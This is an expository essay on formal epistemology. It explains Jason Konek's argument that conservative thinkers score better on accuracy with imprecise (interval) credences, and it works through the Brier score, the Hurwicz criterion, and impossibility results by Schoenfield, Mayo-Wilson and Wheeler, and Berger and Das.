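# Konek's accuracy argument for imprecise credences

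## Imprecise credences and the accuracy argument for precise ones

Konek's accuracy argument for imprecise credences belongs to epistemology, the study of knowledge and rational belief. The philosopher Jason Konek claims that a person who cares more about avoiding error than about pinning down the truth scores better on a measure of closeness to the truth by holding a range of probabilities rather than a single number. The claim is surprising because philosophers had mostly used closeness to the truth to defend single numbers, and Schoenfield (2017), in *The Accuracy and Rationality of Imprecise Credences*, argued that it could not justify requiring a range. Konek made the argument in *Epistemic Conservativity and Imprecise Credence*, in circulation since about 2015, and restated it briefly in *IP Scoring Rules* (2019).

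### Credences and sets of credences

A credence is a degree of confidence in a proposition, from 0 (certainty that it is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). On the orthodox view, probabilism, a rational person's credences obey the laws of probability. Someone with credence 0.7 that it will rain tomorrow must have credence 0.3 that it won't, because exactly one of the two will happen and the credences must add up to 1. Philosophers call credences that obey these laws coherent.

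Probabilists ask for credences to be quite exact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) gives the example of the proposition that the Earth's mean surface temperature will have risen by more than four degrees by 2080. A person might choose a credence of 0.75, but it is hard to see what would make 0.75 a better answer than 0.7497.

The alternative is an imprecise credence, which philosophers model with a set of credence functions instead of one. A credence function assigns a number to each proposition. If the functions in the set assign heads values from 0.3 to 0.7, the imprecise credence in heads is the interval [0.3, 0.7], with 0.3 as the lower probability and 0.7 as the upper. The upper probability of heads always equals 1 minus the lower probability of tails. The intervals leave out some of the information in the set. For example, every function that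 assigns 0.4 to heads assigns 0.6 to tails, but the intervals for heads and tails don't show this.

A person whose credence is a range has no exact credence, not even one hidden from introspection. A puzzle that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961 illustrates this. An urn holds 90 marbles, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and would also rather bet on "not red" than on "not blue". No single probability function fits both preferences, because the first requires red to be more likely than blue and the second requires the opposite. A dislike of unknown odds can explain both choices if the person has credence 1/3 in red and the range [0, 2/3] for blue. The puzzle is weaker evidence about how people ought to think than about how they do think. Some experimenters have found the pattern rarer than textbooks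 suggest, and Al-Najjar and Weinstein attribute it to a suspicion that whoever offers the bet has rigged the odds.

### The Mystery Coin

The main case for ranges rests on a distinction between specific and unspecific evidence. If you learn that a coin's chance of landing heads is exactly 2/3, your evidence is specific. If you learn only that the chance lies between 2/3 and 1, your evidence is unspecific, because it leaves many chances open and favours none of them.

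Schoenfield presents the case with two coins. You know that the Fair Coin is fair, and you know nothing else that bears on how it will land. About the Mystery Coin you know only that its chance of heads lies between 0.05 and 0.95. (In a purer version you know nothing about its bias, and the chance could be anything from 0 to 1.)

Everyone agrees on credence 0.5 for the Fair Coin. James Joyce, a philosopher at the University of Michigan, thinks the same answer is irrational for the Mystery Coin. In a 2005 passage that Schoenfield quotes, Joyce complains that a person with credence 0.5 is "acting as if he has some reason to rule out" the other chances, when the evidence contains no such reason. On Joyce's view, the responsible state of opinion includes, for every number between 0.05 and 0.95, at least one credence function that gives heads that number. He thinks this range is required, not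 just permitted.

Suppose someone offers you the same prize for heads on either coin. If your credence in heads is 0.5 for both, you are indifferent between the bets, and adding a penny to the Mystery Coin prize should be enough to make you choose it. If you have a range of credences for the Mystery Coin, you may have no preference either before or after the penny is added. You are then unable to compare the bets, which is different from being indifferent between them and is possible here only for someone with a range.

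There are still good reasons for a precise credence of 0.5. It seems reasonable that your credence in heads should be the average of the possible chances, each weighted by how likely you think it is. You have no reason to favour any chance over another, so you weight them evenly, following the principle of indifference, the rule of giving equal credence to possibilities when the evidence does not distinguish between them. The average of an even spread from 0.05 to 0.95 is 0.5. This also gives you a single number to use in calculations and bets.

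You can have credence 0.5 in heads for both coins and still treat them differently, though Joyce's complaint might suggest otherwise. If the Fair Coin lands heads once, your credence in heads on the next toss stays at 0.5. If the Mystery Coin lands heads once, averaging over its possible chances raises your credence to 0.635, because the higher chances have become more likely. So someone with credence 0.5 in heads for the Mystery Coin has not ruled out the other chances.

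Such a person has spread confidence evenly over the possible chances. Defenders of ranges can object that this requires a credence of exactly 1/9 that the chance lies between 0.5 and 0.6, and there is no evidence for that figure either. Evenness also depends on how one describes the possibilities. In a puzzle due to Bas van Fraassen, a factory makes cubic boxes with sides of up to two feet, and we must estimate the probability that the next box has a side shorter than one foot. If we spread our confidence evenly over the lengths, the answer is 1/2. If we spread it evenly over the volumes, the answer is 1/8, though the boxes are the same. Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, argues that rational credences should not vary with such differences of presentation, and that an imprecise approach handles them better. The Mystery Coin is an easier case for indifference than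 the boxes, since swapping the labels "heads" and "tails" doesn't change the evidence, and 0.5 is the only single number that respects this symmetry.

### Accuracy and the Brier score

So far, the two sides disagree about what the evidence supports. Accuracy-centred epistemologists appeal to a deeper standard. They hold that accuracy is the basic aim of belief, and that every rule of rational belief, including rules of evidence, has to be justified as a means to it. Joyce shares this view, which creates a problem for him. If the evidence requires a range for the Mystery Coin, and every requirement of evidence rests on accuracy, then there must be an accuracy-based reason to prefer the range. Schoenfield thinks there cannot be one. In *Accuracy and Credal Imprecision*, Berger and Das found the existing arguments for a conflict between accuracy and imprecise credences far from decisive, but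 proved new results that also suggest a conflict.

Accuracy arguments measure accuracy with a scoring rule, a function that gives the penalty for a state of opinion once we know the truth, so lower scores are better. The most familiar is the Brier score, which meteorologists have used to grade forecasts since 1950. It is the squared distance between a credence and the truth value, where truth counts as 1 and falsehood as 0. A forecaster with credence 0.8 in rain scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 if it rains and 0.8² = 0.64 if it stays dry.

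The Brier score has a property called strict propriety: anyone with coherent credences expects those credences to score better than any others. To see why, take a person whose credence in rain is p, and who wonders how well some credence x would do. The person gives probability p to the penalty (1 − x)² and probability 1 − p to the penalty x², so the expected penalty is

p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x² = (x − p)² + p(1 − p).

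The term p(1 − p) does not depend on x, and (x − p)² reaches its minimum of zero when x = p. Someone with credence 0.7 expects a penalty of 0.21 from keeping it and 0.25 from changing it to either 0.5 or 0.9.

Many natural-looking measures lack this property. If the penalty were the plain distance from the truth, a person with credence 0.7 would expect a penalty of 0.42 from staying at 0.7 and only 0.30 from moving to certainty. If it were the cube of the distance, a person with credence 0.8 would expect to do best at about 0.67. In *Accuracy and Coherence* (2009), Joyce regards this as a serious defect. Adapting reasoning from Allan Gibbard, he argues that such people's own beliefs give them reason not to rely on those beliefs. A fair coin or die can clearly justify an intermediate credence, so a measure of accuracy should not give everyone who holds one a reason to abandon it. Some disagree,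 including Patrick Maher, who has defended plain distance.

Measuring inaccuracy by squared distance also slightly favours caution. If a proposition is true and your credence in it is 0.6, moving up to 0.7 reduces the squared distance by 0.07, while moving down to 0.5 increases it by 0.09. Joyce connects this asymmetry with William James's remark that we have two competing duties as thinkers, to believe the truth and to avoid error. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* uses the term "epistemic conservatism" for the attitude that a false yes-or-no belief is worse than a true one is good. Konek's argument concerns people with a preference of this kind, and his scoring rule extends it to ranges.

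### The dominance argument for probabilism

Joyce's argument for probabilism starts with people whose credences break the laws of probability. Suppose Ann has credence 0.6 in heads and also 0.6 in tails. If the coin lands heads, her Brier scores for the two propositions sum to (1 − 0.6)² + (0 − 0.6)² = 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52. If it lands tails, the sum is also 0.52. With credences of 0.5 and 0.5, she would have scored 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 either way. (Joyce averages over propositions instead of adding, which only halves these figures.) Ann can work this out before the toss, without any evidence about the coin. Philosophers call a state of opinion dominated when it scores worse than a particular rival however the world turns out.

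The example does not depend on the symmetry of Ann's credences. Someone with credence 0.7 in heads and 0.5 in tails scores 0.34 if the coin lands heads and 0.74 if it lands tails. Taking 0.1 off each credence lowers these scores to 0.32 and 0.72. Geometrically, each pair of credences is a point in a square, with heads on one axis and tails on the other. The coherent pairs form the diagonal line between (1, 0), the truth if the coin lands heads, and (0, 1), the truth if it lands tails. A perpendicular from any point off the line meets the line at a point that is closer to both ends, by Pythagoras's theorem.

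Strict propriety is enough to prove that no rival scores better than coherent credences in every case. If a rival did score better than your coherent credences in every case, you would have to expect it to score better, and strict propriety rules that out.

Bruno de Finetti proved that, under the Brier score, credences avoid being dominated if and only if they are coherent. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2011), in *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities*, present this result alongside de Finetti's other test of coherence, which asks whether a person's betting prices expose that person to a sure loss. In 1998 Joyce turned the idea into an argument about rational belief and tried to make it independent of the Brier score. He proposed several conditions on any reasonable measure of inaccuracy, including that a compromise halfway between two equally inaccurate credence functions must be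 more accurate than either. Maher replied in 2002 that Joyce's reasons show only that the compromise must be no less accurate. Plain distance meets this weaker condition, but the argument fails if inaccuracy is measured that way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Accuracy and Veritist Accounts of Epistemic Utility for Credences* gives an example with three propositions, exactly one of which is true. By plain distance, credence 1/3 in each has a total penalty of 4/3. Credence 0 in all three has a penalty of 1, whichever is true, even though a person with those credences is certain of something impossible.

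Joyce's 2009 theorem assumes less. It covers any set of propositions exactly one of which is true, and any scoring rule that meets three conditions. First, the penalties must be finite and vary continuously with the credences. Second, moving credences closer to the truth must always lower the penalty. Third, the rule must satisfy what Joyce calls coherent admissibility (admissibility for short), which means that no coherent credence function is even weakly dominated, that is, never scores better than some rival and sometimes scores worse. (In a later correction, Joyce strengthened this condition to exclude rivals that tie everywhere.) Under these conditions, every incoherent credence function is dominated by a coherent one.

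The argument depends mostly on admissibility, which Joyce defends by appeal to objective chance. He argues that, for any coherent assignment of credences, you could learn that those numbers are the chances and learn nothing else relevant. You ought then to adopt them as your credences, so a sensible measure of accuracy should not rule them out in advance. Alan Hájek has objected that some propositions, such as those about the chances themselves, may have no chances to learn. Aaron Bronfman worried instead that two reasonable scoring rules might each recommend that Ann move to coherent credences but disagree about which, so that every move she could make would be risky by one rule or the other. Joyce replies that only one scoring rule is right in any given context, even if we do not know which.

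### Single numbers and sets

Joyce's formal framework assumes a believer with sharp degrees of confidence, so his theorem compares only credences that assign one number to each proposition. The theorem rules out Ann's credences but does not single out one alternative. Credences of 0.9 in heads and 0.1 in tails are undominated, as are 0.5 and 0.5. Deriving 0.5 for the Mystery Coin from accuracy requires a further rule, such as choosing the credence whose worst possible score is best. A credence of 0.5 in heads scores 0.25 however the coin lands, whereas 0.6 could score as badly as 0.36 and 0.9 as badly as 0.81. Konek lists the principle of indifference among the norms that philosophers have justified with scoring rules, and his own decision rule is related to this cautious, worst-case rule.

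None of this applies yet to the interval [0.3, 0.7]. An interval of credences in heads is not a single point in the square, so its accuracy cannot be compared with that of 0.5 until someone defines a score for sets of credences. If the Mystery Coin lands heads, the committee members above 0.5 are closer to the truth than a person with credence 0.5, and the members below 0.5 are further away. The Brier formula does not determine how to combine their scores. Strict propriety does not carry over automatically either, because a member with credence 0.3 expects 0.3 to score best, a member with credence 0.7 expects 0.7 to score best, and the committee as a whole has no single expectation. The dominance argument gives people with exact credences a reason to make them coherent, but no reason to have exact credences in the first place.

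## How Konek's score and decision rule favour a range

### Two aims and one weighted sum

Konek's score for sets starts from William James's two duties, to believe the truth and to avoid error. These duties conflict, because a person could fulfil the first completely by believing everything and the second by believing nothing. James thought that evidence alone does not settle how to rank them, and that people rank them differently depending on temperament.

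The ranking clearly affects which yes-or-no beliefs you should hold. Pettigrew (2021), in *Epistemic Risk and the Demands of Rationality*, reconstructs an argument by Thomas Kelly that gives a true belief the value R, a false belief the value −W and suspended judgement the value 0. If a proposition has probability r, believing it has an expected value of rR − (1 − r)W. This is above 0, the value of suspending judgement, when r is greater than W/(R + W). Suppose you are about to draw a ball from an urn that holds seven purple balls and three green ones. If you think a false belief is twice as bad as a true one is good, your threshold is 2/3, and you should believe that the ball will be purple. If you think it is three times as bad, your threshold is 3/4, and you should suspend judgement. So two people who agree completely about the evidence can differ on whether they should believe that the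 ball will be purple.

Isaac Levi, whose work Konek builds on, made the trade-off into a score for everything a person fully believes:

value = α × E + (1 − α) × T.

E is 1 if all the beliefs are true and 0 if any is false. T runs from 0 to 1 and measures how informative the beliefs are, which for Levi included their simplicity and explanatory power. The weight α (alpha) is the priority the person gives to avoiding error. Suppose α is 0.7, the belief that it will rain tomorrow has an informativeness of 0.2, and the belief that it will rain tomorrow afternoon has an informativeness of 0.6. The safer belief scores 0.76 if it rains at any time tomorrow. The bolder one scores 0.88 if it rains in the afternoon, but only 0.18 if it rains only in the morning.

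### Scoring a set by its best and worst members

Konek keeps Levi's weighted sum but applies it to sets of credence functions, and he measures penalties instead of value. He holds that a set avoids error to the extent that it leaves accurate credence functions open, and pins down the truth to the extent that it rules inaccurate ones out. His score is therefore

α × (penalty of the set's most accurate member) + (1 − α) × (penalty of its least accurate member).

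Any strictly proper rule, such as the Brier score, can supply the two penalties.

The comparison with full belief helps explain why Konek measures the avoidance of error by the best member of the set. People who suspend judgement avoid error because they have not excluded the truth. Similarly, someone with the range [0.3, 0.7] for heads has not excluded 0.7, which is a fairly accurate credence if the coin lands heads, whereas someone with credence 0.5 has excluded it. Adding members to a set can make its best member more accurate and its worst member less accurate, but never the reverse. Widening a range therefore serves the first aim at the expense of the second.

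Both terms are necessary. Without the penalty for the worst member, only the best member would count, and the range [0, 1] would get a perfect score for every proposition because it always contains the truth value. Carr points out in *Chancy Accuracy and Imprecise Credence* that the only rational response to uncertainty would then be to have no opinion at all.

Konek calls the score conservative when α is high. His "conservativity" is unrelated to what is often called conservatism elsewhere in epistemology, the view that already having a belief gives you some reason to keep it.

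Konek admits that scores of this form are too simple. For example, they depend only on the lowest and highest credences in a set, so a set containing just 0.3 and 0.7 scores the same as the whole interval between them. The score can therefore favour spread-out opinions, but it gives no reason why the set should have no gaps. In *Evaluating imprecise forecasts*, Konek (2023) later proposed a different family of scores for a person's judgements about which gambles are desirable. These scores also have two parts, since they average the error of making false judgements and the error of failing to make true ones.

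### The Hurwicz criterion

A score gives the penalty for a state of opinion in each possible world. To choose a state before knowing which world is actual, a person also needs a decision rule. The usual rule is to minimise the expected penalty, which requires probabilities. Konek's argument is about priors, the opinions a person has before any evidence comes in, so there are no probabilities to use yet.

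Konek therefore turns to the Hurwicz criterion, which the economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed in 1951. For penalties, it ranks each option by

β × (its worst penalty) + (1 − β) × (its best penalty),

and the option with the lowest total wins. The weight β (beta) is a measure of caution, and Konek calls the rule conservative when β is at least 1/2. Pettigrew (2015), in *Jamesian epistemology formalised*, illustrates it with an umbrella. Carrying one costs you 10 if it rains and 6 if it doesn't. Leaving it at home costs 12 if it rains and nothing if it doesn't. The totals are 6 + 4β with the umbrella and 12β without, so you should take it only if β is above 3/4.

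When β is 1, only the worst case counts, which can be too cautious. Pettigrew compares an option that yields about 1 whatever happens with one that yields either very slightly less than 1 or 1,000. The worst-case rule requires the first, while the Hurwicz criterion allows the second for anyone who gives the best case even a little weight. But when there are three or more possible worlds, the Hurwicz criterion still ignores every outcome between the best and the worst. Pettigrew fixes this by ranking the outcomes from best to worst and giving each position its own weight. With only two possible worlds, his rule and the Hurwicz criterion agree.

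The weights α and β are easy to confuse because Konek means both to express the same conservative attitude. He uses α to compare the members of one set within a single world, and β to compare how one set does in different worlds. Similarly, economists can describe a cautious investor by saying that each extra pound is worth less to the investor than the last, or by saying that the investor follows a cautious rule, and Konek's approach combines both kinds of description.

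Konek shows that, for any conservative score and any conservative Hurwicz criterion, some imprecise prior is optimal. He concludes that a person with precise priors takes too much risk with the accuracy of those opinions.

### The result for one coin

Take a single proposition, heads, and the Brier score. Of the credences in the interval [x, y], x is the most accurate if the coin lands tails and y is the most accurate if it lands heads. Konek's score is therefore

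αx² + (1 − α)y² if the coin lands tails, and

α(1 − y)² + (1 − α)(1 − x)² if it lands heads.

Let α be 0.7. If the coin lands tails, the interval [0.3, 0.7] scores 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, and by symmetry it scores the same if the coin lands heads. A precise credence of 0.5 keeps its Brier score of 0.25, because its best and worst members are the same. The interval [0, 1], which represents a complete lack of opinion, scores 0.30 either way, so the moderate range does better than both.

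Among intervals centred on 0.5, [1 − α, α] has the best score. An interval that extends a distance h on each side of 0.5 scores 0.25 + h² − (2α − 1)h, where lower is better. This is lowest when h = α − 1/2, which gives a score of α(1 − α). With α at 0.6 the best symmetric interval is [0.4, 0.6], and with α at 0.9 it is [0.1, 0.9].

### Which weight produces the range

Konek's result mentions two conservative weights, but a short calculation of a kind that his 2019 paper does not include suggests that α alone produces the imprecision. Take any precise credence c strictly between 0 and 1, and widen it by a small amount h on each side. The penalty if the coin lands tails changes from c² to

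c² + h² − 2(2α − 1)ch.

The penalty if the coin lands heads changes in the same way, with 1 − c in place of c. If α is above 1/2, the last term outweighs h² when h is small enough, so both penalties fall. For example, with α at 0.7, a precise credence of 0.9 has a penalty of 0.01 if the coin lands heads and 0.81 if it lands tails. The range [0.85, 0.95] has penalties of 0.0085 and 0.7765. So for every precise credence except certainty, some range dominates it. This result does not depend on the choice of decision rule.

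If α is exactly 1/2, the last term disappears and widening only adds h² to both penalties, so precise credences do better. Konek states his general result for α ≥ 1/2, but later in the paper he says that only precise credences are undominated when α is 1/2 or less. The general result therefore holds only if α is strictly greater than 1/2.

β mainly determines the range's position. If β is at least 1/2, the Hurwicz total for any state of opinion is at least the average of its two penalties. The interval [1 − α, α] has the lowest average of all intervals, and its two penalties are equal, so its total equals its average. It is therefore the best choice for every conservative β, from 0.5 to 1. The table shows this for α = 0.7, along with the result when β is 0.3.

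| State of opinion | Score if heads | Score if tails | Hurwicz total, β = 0.6 | Hurwicz total, β = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| [0, 1] | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| [0.3, 0.7] | 0.21 | 0.21 | **0.21** | 0.21 |
| [0.5, 0.845] | 0.092 | 0.389 | 0.270 | **0.181** |

A person with β at 0.3 gives more weight to the best case and is willing to lean towards heads or tails. The best choice is still a range, either [0.5, 0.845] for leaning towards heads or its mirror image, [0.155, 0.5], for leaning towards tails. Only someone who ignores the worst case entirely, with β at 0, becomes certain.

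This makes Konek's description of precise priors as an overly risky bet somewhat misleading. A credence of 0.5 in heads scores 0.25 however the coin lands, so in the ordinary sense it involves no risk. The range [0.3, 0.7] is better because it scores 0.21 either way. People who reject the range may do so because they deny that the best member of a set should count for more than the worst, which requires no special taste for gambling.

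### Pettigrew's precise priors

Pettigrew applies the Hurwicz criterion without Konek's score, to precise credences only, with a strictly proper rule as the penalty. In the case of one coin, anyone with β at 1/2 or more should have credence 0.5 in heads. Someone with β at 0.3 should have credence 0.7 in either heads or tails, and may choose which. Konek's score gives the same answers when α is 1/2. Caution across possible worlds therefore leads to a precise credence in the middle, and turning that credence into a range also requires a preference within the set.

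With more possibilities, Pettigrew's rule can require quite bold opinions. Suppose someone has picked a number from 1 to 9 and you have no idea which. If you give the best case a weight of 1/9 or less, the rule requires you to have credence 1/9 in each number. If you give it a weight of 1/2, the rule requires you to choose one number and have credence 1/2 in it and 1/16 in each of the others.

A reader, Sophie, commented on the 2015 essay that a rule that tells people to favour a number arbitrarily is not rational. Pettigrew replied that James would trace her reaction to an aversion to epistemic risk. He allowed that there may be a good reason for this aversion, but agreed with James that W. K. Clifford, who thought it always wrong to believe anything on insufficient evidence, had not shown what it is. Sophie's complaint does not apply to Konek's conservative thinkers in the coin case, because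 the range [1 − α, α] treats heads and tails alike.

Sophie's second comment matters more for Konek. People usually defend strict propriety by saying that rational credences should minimise expected penalty, so it is strange to choose the credences with a different rule, the Hurwicz criterion. Pettigrew agreed that this defence would not work here and offered another that does not rely on expected penalties.

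Konek's score also takes its penalties from a strictly proper rule. If the penalty were instead the plain distance from the truth, an interval extending h on each side of 0.5 would score 0.5 − (2α − 1)h. For any α above 1/2, this score keeps falling as the interval widens, so anyone with such an α and a conservative β should then have the range [0, 1]. The moderate ranges in Konek's examples therefore depend on strict propriety as well as on α.

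### A curve of intervals for each α

Konek shows that each α above 1/2 has its own family of undominated intervals, including [1 − α, α]. They form a curve when he plots the lower end of each interval against the upper end. With α at 0.7, the curve includes [0.1, 0.377], [0.3, 0.7], [0.4, 0.784] and [0.9, 0.98].

His formula for the curve becomes simpler if we turn credences into odds, by dividing each credence by 1 minus itself. An interval is undominated when

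odds of the upper end = (α/(1 − α))² × odds of the lower end.

For α = 0.7, the multiplier is 49/9, or about 5.44. A lower end of 0.1 has odds of 1/9. Multiplying by 5.44 gives odds of 0.605, which correspond to an upper end of 0.377. When α is 1/2, the multiplier is 1, so the two ends coincide and the curve consists of precise credences. Strict propriety also explains why the curve is the same whichever strictly proper rule supplies the penalties.

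The formula can also be used to work out a person's α from their interval, provided both ends are strictly between 0 and 1, because each such interval lies on exactly one curve. In Konek's examples, [0.238, 0.393] corresponds to α = 0.59 and [0.668, 0.966] to α = 0.791. Joyce's range for the Mystery Coin, [0.05, 0.95], corresponds to α = 0.95.

On Konek's account, two people can share all their evidence, agree about how strong it is, and still have different opinions. If a person with α at 1/2 has credence 0.5, someone with α at 0.7 has the range [0.3, 0.7]. If the first person's credence is 0.4, the second person's range might be about [0.21, 0.59]. Konek accepts that the difference comes from their attitudes to error and truth. Carr objects that ranges were supposed to be justified by how little the evidence reveals about the chances, and that this account leaves that out. For example,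 a conservative thinker with α at 0.7 starts with [0.3, 0.7] for the Mystery Coin, whether the evidence limits its chance of heads to between 0.05 and 0.95 or allows anything from 0 to 1.

### Horowitz's doubt

Horowitz, in *Epistemic Value and the “Jamesian Goals”*, doubts that James's two aims can affect rational credences at all. In her example, two people have the same evidence about an election. One cares more about believing the truth and has credence 0.7 that the Democrat will win. The other cares more about avoiding error and has credence 0.6. Horowitz doubts that their different values make both credences rational, though it may seem that they do.

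Horowitz argues that accuracy theory cannot support this. Strictly proper rules can differ in how severely they punish large errors, but under all of them a person with credence 0.7 expects 0.7 to do best. They also all support the same way of revising credences on new evidence. If the two people started with the same priors, they should therefore end up with the same credence, whatever their values. The slight caution of the Brier score, which Joyce connected with James, does not change which credence a person should have.

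Konek's score avoids this result because it is not strictly proper for precise credences. With α at 0.7, a person with credence 0.5 in heads expects a penalty of 0.25 from keeping it and 0.21 from switching to [0.3, 0.7]. Horowitz thinks it is a drawback if people can expect to do better by switching away from their own credences. She borrows an example from David Lewis, in which a consumer magazine recommends a rival as more reliable. If the two magazines recommend different toasters, a reader who trusts the first cannot consistently follow its advice. A defender of Konek can reply that a conservative person should not have had the precise credence in the first place, but only by assuming that Konek's score is the right measure of accuracy.

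Konek and Pettigrew both take another route that Horowitz leaves open, in which values help people choose their priors and play no further part. Horowitz notes that this requires one decision rule for priors and another for everything afterwards. In ordinary choices, by contrast, a taste for salty food can guide what you order throughout your life. Carr asks what could justify separate rules for "superbabies", imaginary thinkers who have no evidence yet. Pettigrew answers that a person choosing priors has no probabilities with which to calculate an expected score, but can use the ordinary rule once the priors are in place. This answer works less well for Konek, because someone whose prior is a range still has no single expected score to minimise.

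## Theorems and objections against scoring imprecise credences

Under a strictly proper score, people with precise credences expect every alternative to score worse, so they have a reason to keep the credences they have. Statisticians and philosophers have asked whether any score could give people with imprecise credences the same reason. Their results are mostly negative, and the later ones depend on a premise that Konek's score violates.

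### No strictly proper score for ranges

Seidenfeld and colleagues imagine a forecaster who reports a lower and an upper probability of rain and later receives a penalty that depends on whether it rains. They wanted a score under which a forecaster with the range [0.3, 0.7] does best by reporting that range. They proved that no score does this for every range if its penalties are single real numbers that vary continuously with the ends of the reported range.

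One natural way to score a range is to add its width to the Brier score of its more accurate end. The range [0.25, 0.75] for rain then gets a penalty of 0.0625 + 0.5 = 0.5625 whether or not it rains. A precise 0.5 gets a penalty of only 0.25, so nobody with that range would report it.

The general difficulty is that a range has two ends, but the penalty for each outcome is one number. We can plot every range as a point on a map, with its lower end on one axis, its upper end on the other, and its penalty if it rains as the height of the ground. Two separate paths from a low point to a high point both pass through every height in between, so some different ranges have the same penalty if it rains. Of two such ranges, one does at least as well as the other if it stays dry, and therefore at least as well in both cases. A person who holds the other range cannot regard their own range as uniquely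 best.

Seidenfeld and colleagues found a strictly proper score that is not a single number. They score the lower and upper ends of a forecast separately, and compare the upper-end scores only when the lower-end scores tie. A lower end of x receives a penalty of (1 − x)² if it rains and 1 + x² if it stays dry. If the probability of rain is P, the expected penalty is x² − 2Px + 1. For a forecaster with the range [0.3, 0.7], this is highest when P is 0.3, so a forecaster who minimizes the worst expected penalty will report a lower end of 0.3. With a mirror-image penalty for the upper end, the same forecaster will report 0.7.

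This is a good way to obtain honest reports but an odd measure of accuracy. Berger and Das point out that a credence of 0.5 gets the pair of scores (0.25, 1.25) if the proposition is true and (1.25, 0.25) if it is false, though 0.5 is equally far from the truth in both cases.

### The consequence for Joyce

Joyce wants to keep both accuracy and imprecise credences. He also accepts strict immodesty, the principle that rational thinkers regard only their own state of opinion as rational. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler (2016) generalised the theorem in *Scoring imprecise credences* and showed that these commitments are incompatible with continuous numerical penalties. Allowing infinite penalties does not help, and a discontinuous score would have to jump almost everywhere.

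Joyce responds by denying that a range's inaccuracy has to be a single number. It might instead be the set of its members' penalties. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler reply that precise credences raise the same difficulty. Someone may be right about the rain in Seattle and wrong about the location of Munich, and how to combine the accuracy of these two opinions into one number is not obvious. If Joyce gave up numerical measures of inaccuracy altogether, he would also undermine the existing accuracy arguments for probabilism.

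They advise him to give up strict immodesty instead. Joyce's argument against credences that undermine themselves does not apply to people who think other credences would be just as accurate as their own. It supports only mild immodesty, on which rational thinkers regard their own state as rational but may regard other states as rational too.

Mild immodesty does allow numerical scores for ranges, but Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler prove, under certain assumptions, that every range must then have exactly the same penalties as some precise credence within it. For example, a score could give each range the same penalties as its midpoint, which would make [0, 1] and 0.5 equally accurate. The proof assumes continuity and a few modest conditions, such as that adding a less accurate member to a set never improves the set's score.

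They are content with this result because they think that evidence, not accuracy, justifies ranges. A historian may know that President Chester Arthur wore mutton chops, while someone else believes it only because he thinks all nineteenth-century presidents did. The two beliefs are equally accurate, but the historian has much better evidence. Konek cannot accept this view because he claims that the range itself scores better on accuracy.

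### A precise match for every range

Schoenfield gave a short proof of a similar result. She assumes that penalties are numbers between 0 and 1, that they vary continuously for precise credences, and that no coherent state is even weakly dominated. The last assumption extends Joyce's admissibility from single credence functions to sets of them.

Suppose a range for heads has a penalty of 0.21 if the coin lands heads. As a precise credence in heads falls from 1 to 0, its Brier score if the coin lands heads rises continuously from 0 to 1, so some precise credence, about 0.542, also has a penalty of 0.21. If the two had different penalties for tails, the one with the lower penalty would weakly dominate the other, because they tie for heads. Admissibility rules this out, so they must also tie for tails. The same reasoning applies to any range.

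Schoenfield adds that rationality cannot require a state if some other state is never less accurate than it. If all epistemic requirements come from accuracy, then nobody ever has to have a range of credences about the Mystery Coin.

The second step of the proof fails for Konek's score. With α at 0.7, the range [0.3, 0.7] has a penalty of 0.21 whether the coin lands heads or tails. A precise credence of 0.542 has the same penalty if the coin lands heads, but a penalty of about 0.29 if it lands tails. The range therefore weakly dominates the precise credence, which violates admissibility.

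Schoenfield defends admissibility from a view her opponents hold. If evidence about chances can require a range of credences, as Joyce thinks, it would be strange for it to require a range when an alternative is sometimes more accurate and never less accurate.

Dropping numerical accuracy scores doesn't help defend Joyce's range for the Mystery Coin either. A person with the range [0.05, 0.95] for heads has the same range for tails, so however the coin lands, they have that range for one truth and one falsehood. If accuracy depends only on credences and truth values, the range is as accurate when the coin lands heads as when it lands tails, and the same is true of a credence of 0.5. So if the range were more accurate than 0.5 in one case, it would be more accurate in both, which admissibility rules out.

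A credence of 0.5 is also never more accurate than the range. So accuracy cannot explain why someone who knows that a coin is fair must have credence 0.5. Schoenfield concludes that accuracy-centred epistemologists should deny that evidence even permits such ranges. Berger and Das are less sure, because there may be accuracy-based reasons against those members of the range that conflict with the known chance.

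### Dice with four and five sides

Schoenfield's numerical proof covers only a proposition and its negation. Someone who also has opinions about the coin's bias must consider at least four possibilities, because the coin may be fair or biased and may land heads or tails. A range and a precise state could tie in one possibility and each do better in some of the others, so neither would dominate.

Berger and Das close this gap by scoring one proposition at a time. They assume that the accuracy of a whole state depends only on the accuracy of its attitude to each proposition. By Schoenfield's reasoning, each range then has a matching number. Together, these numbers form a precise state that is exactly as accurate as the imprecise one.

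The matching numbers need not be coherent. Suppose you have a four-sided die and a five-sided die, you know nothing about their biases, and you give every side the range [0, 1]. The matching number depends only on the range, so every side gets the same number r. The numbers for the four-sided die sum to 1 only if r is 1/4, and those for the five-sided die only if r is 1/5, so at least one of the two precise states is incoherent. By Joyce's theorem, some coherent state dominates it. That coherent state also dominates the equally accurate set of ranges, so admissibility fails. Berger and Das conclude that no score can meet all their conditions and still support the dominance argument for probabilism.

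Berger and Das's assumption about separate propositions is open to doubt. If we take all the coherent credence functions that give heads a value from 0.2 to 0.8 and add an incoherent one that gives 0.8 to both heads and tails, the range for each proposition is still [0.2, 0.8]. On their assumption, the addition therefore makes no difference to accuracy. They accept this consequence and suggest a separate rule against incoherent members. Konek's score violates their assumption as well as admissibility, because it compares the set's best and worst members, which are whole credence functions.

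### Precise credences as dominated states

Konek's picture of accuracy suggests a reason to reject admissibility. If avoiding error and pinning down the truth are competing goods, some states will give up too much of one for too little of the other. Once a person has decided how much each good matters, those states should score worse than some alternative however the world turns out. With α at 0.7, moving from 0.5 to [0.3, 0.7] reduces the penalty for the best member from 0.25 to 0.09, which lowers the weighted total by 0.112. It raises the penalty for the worst member from 0.25 to 0.49, which adds 0.072. Someone who accepts these weights should expect 0.5 to be dominated.

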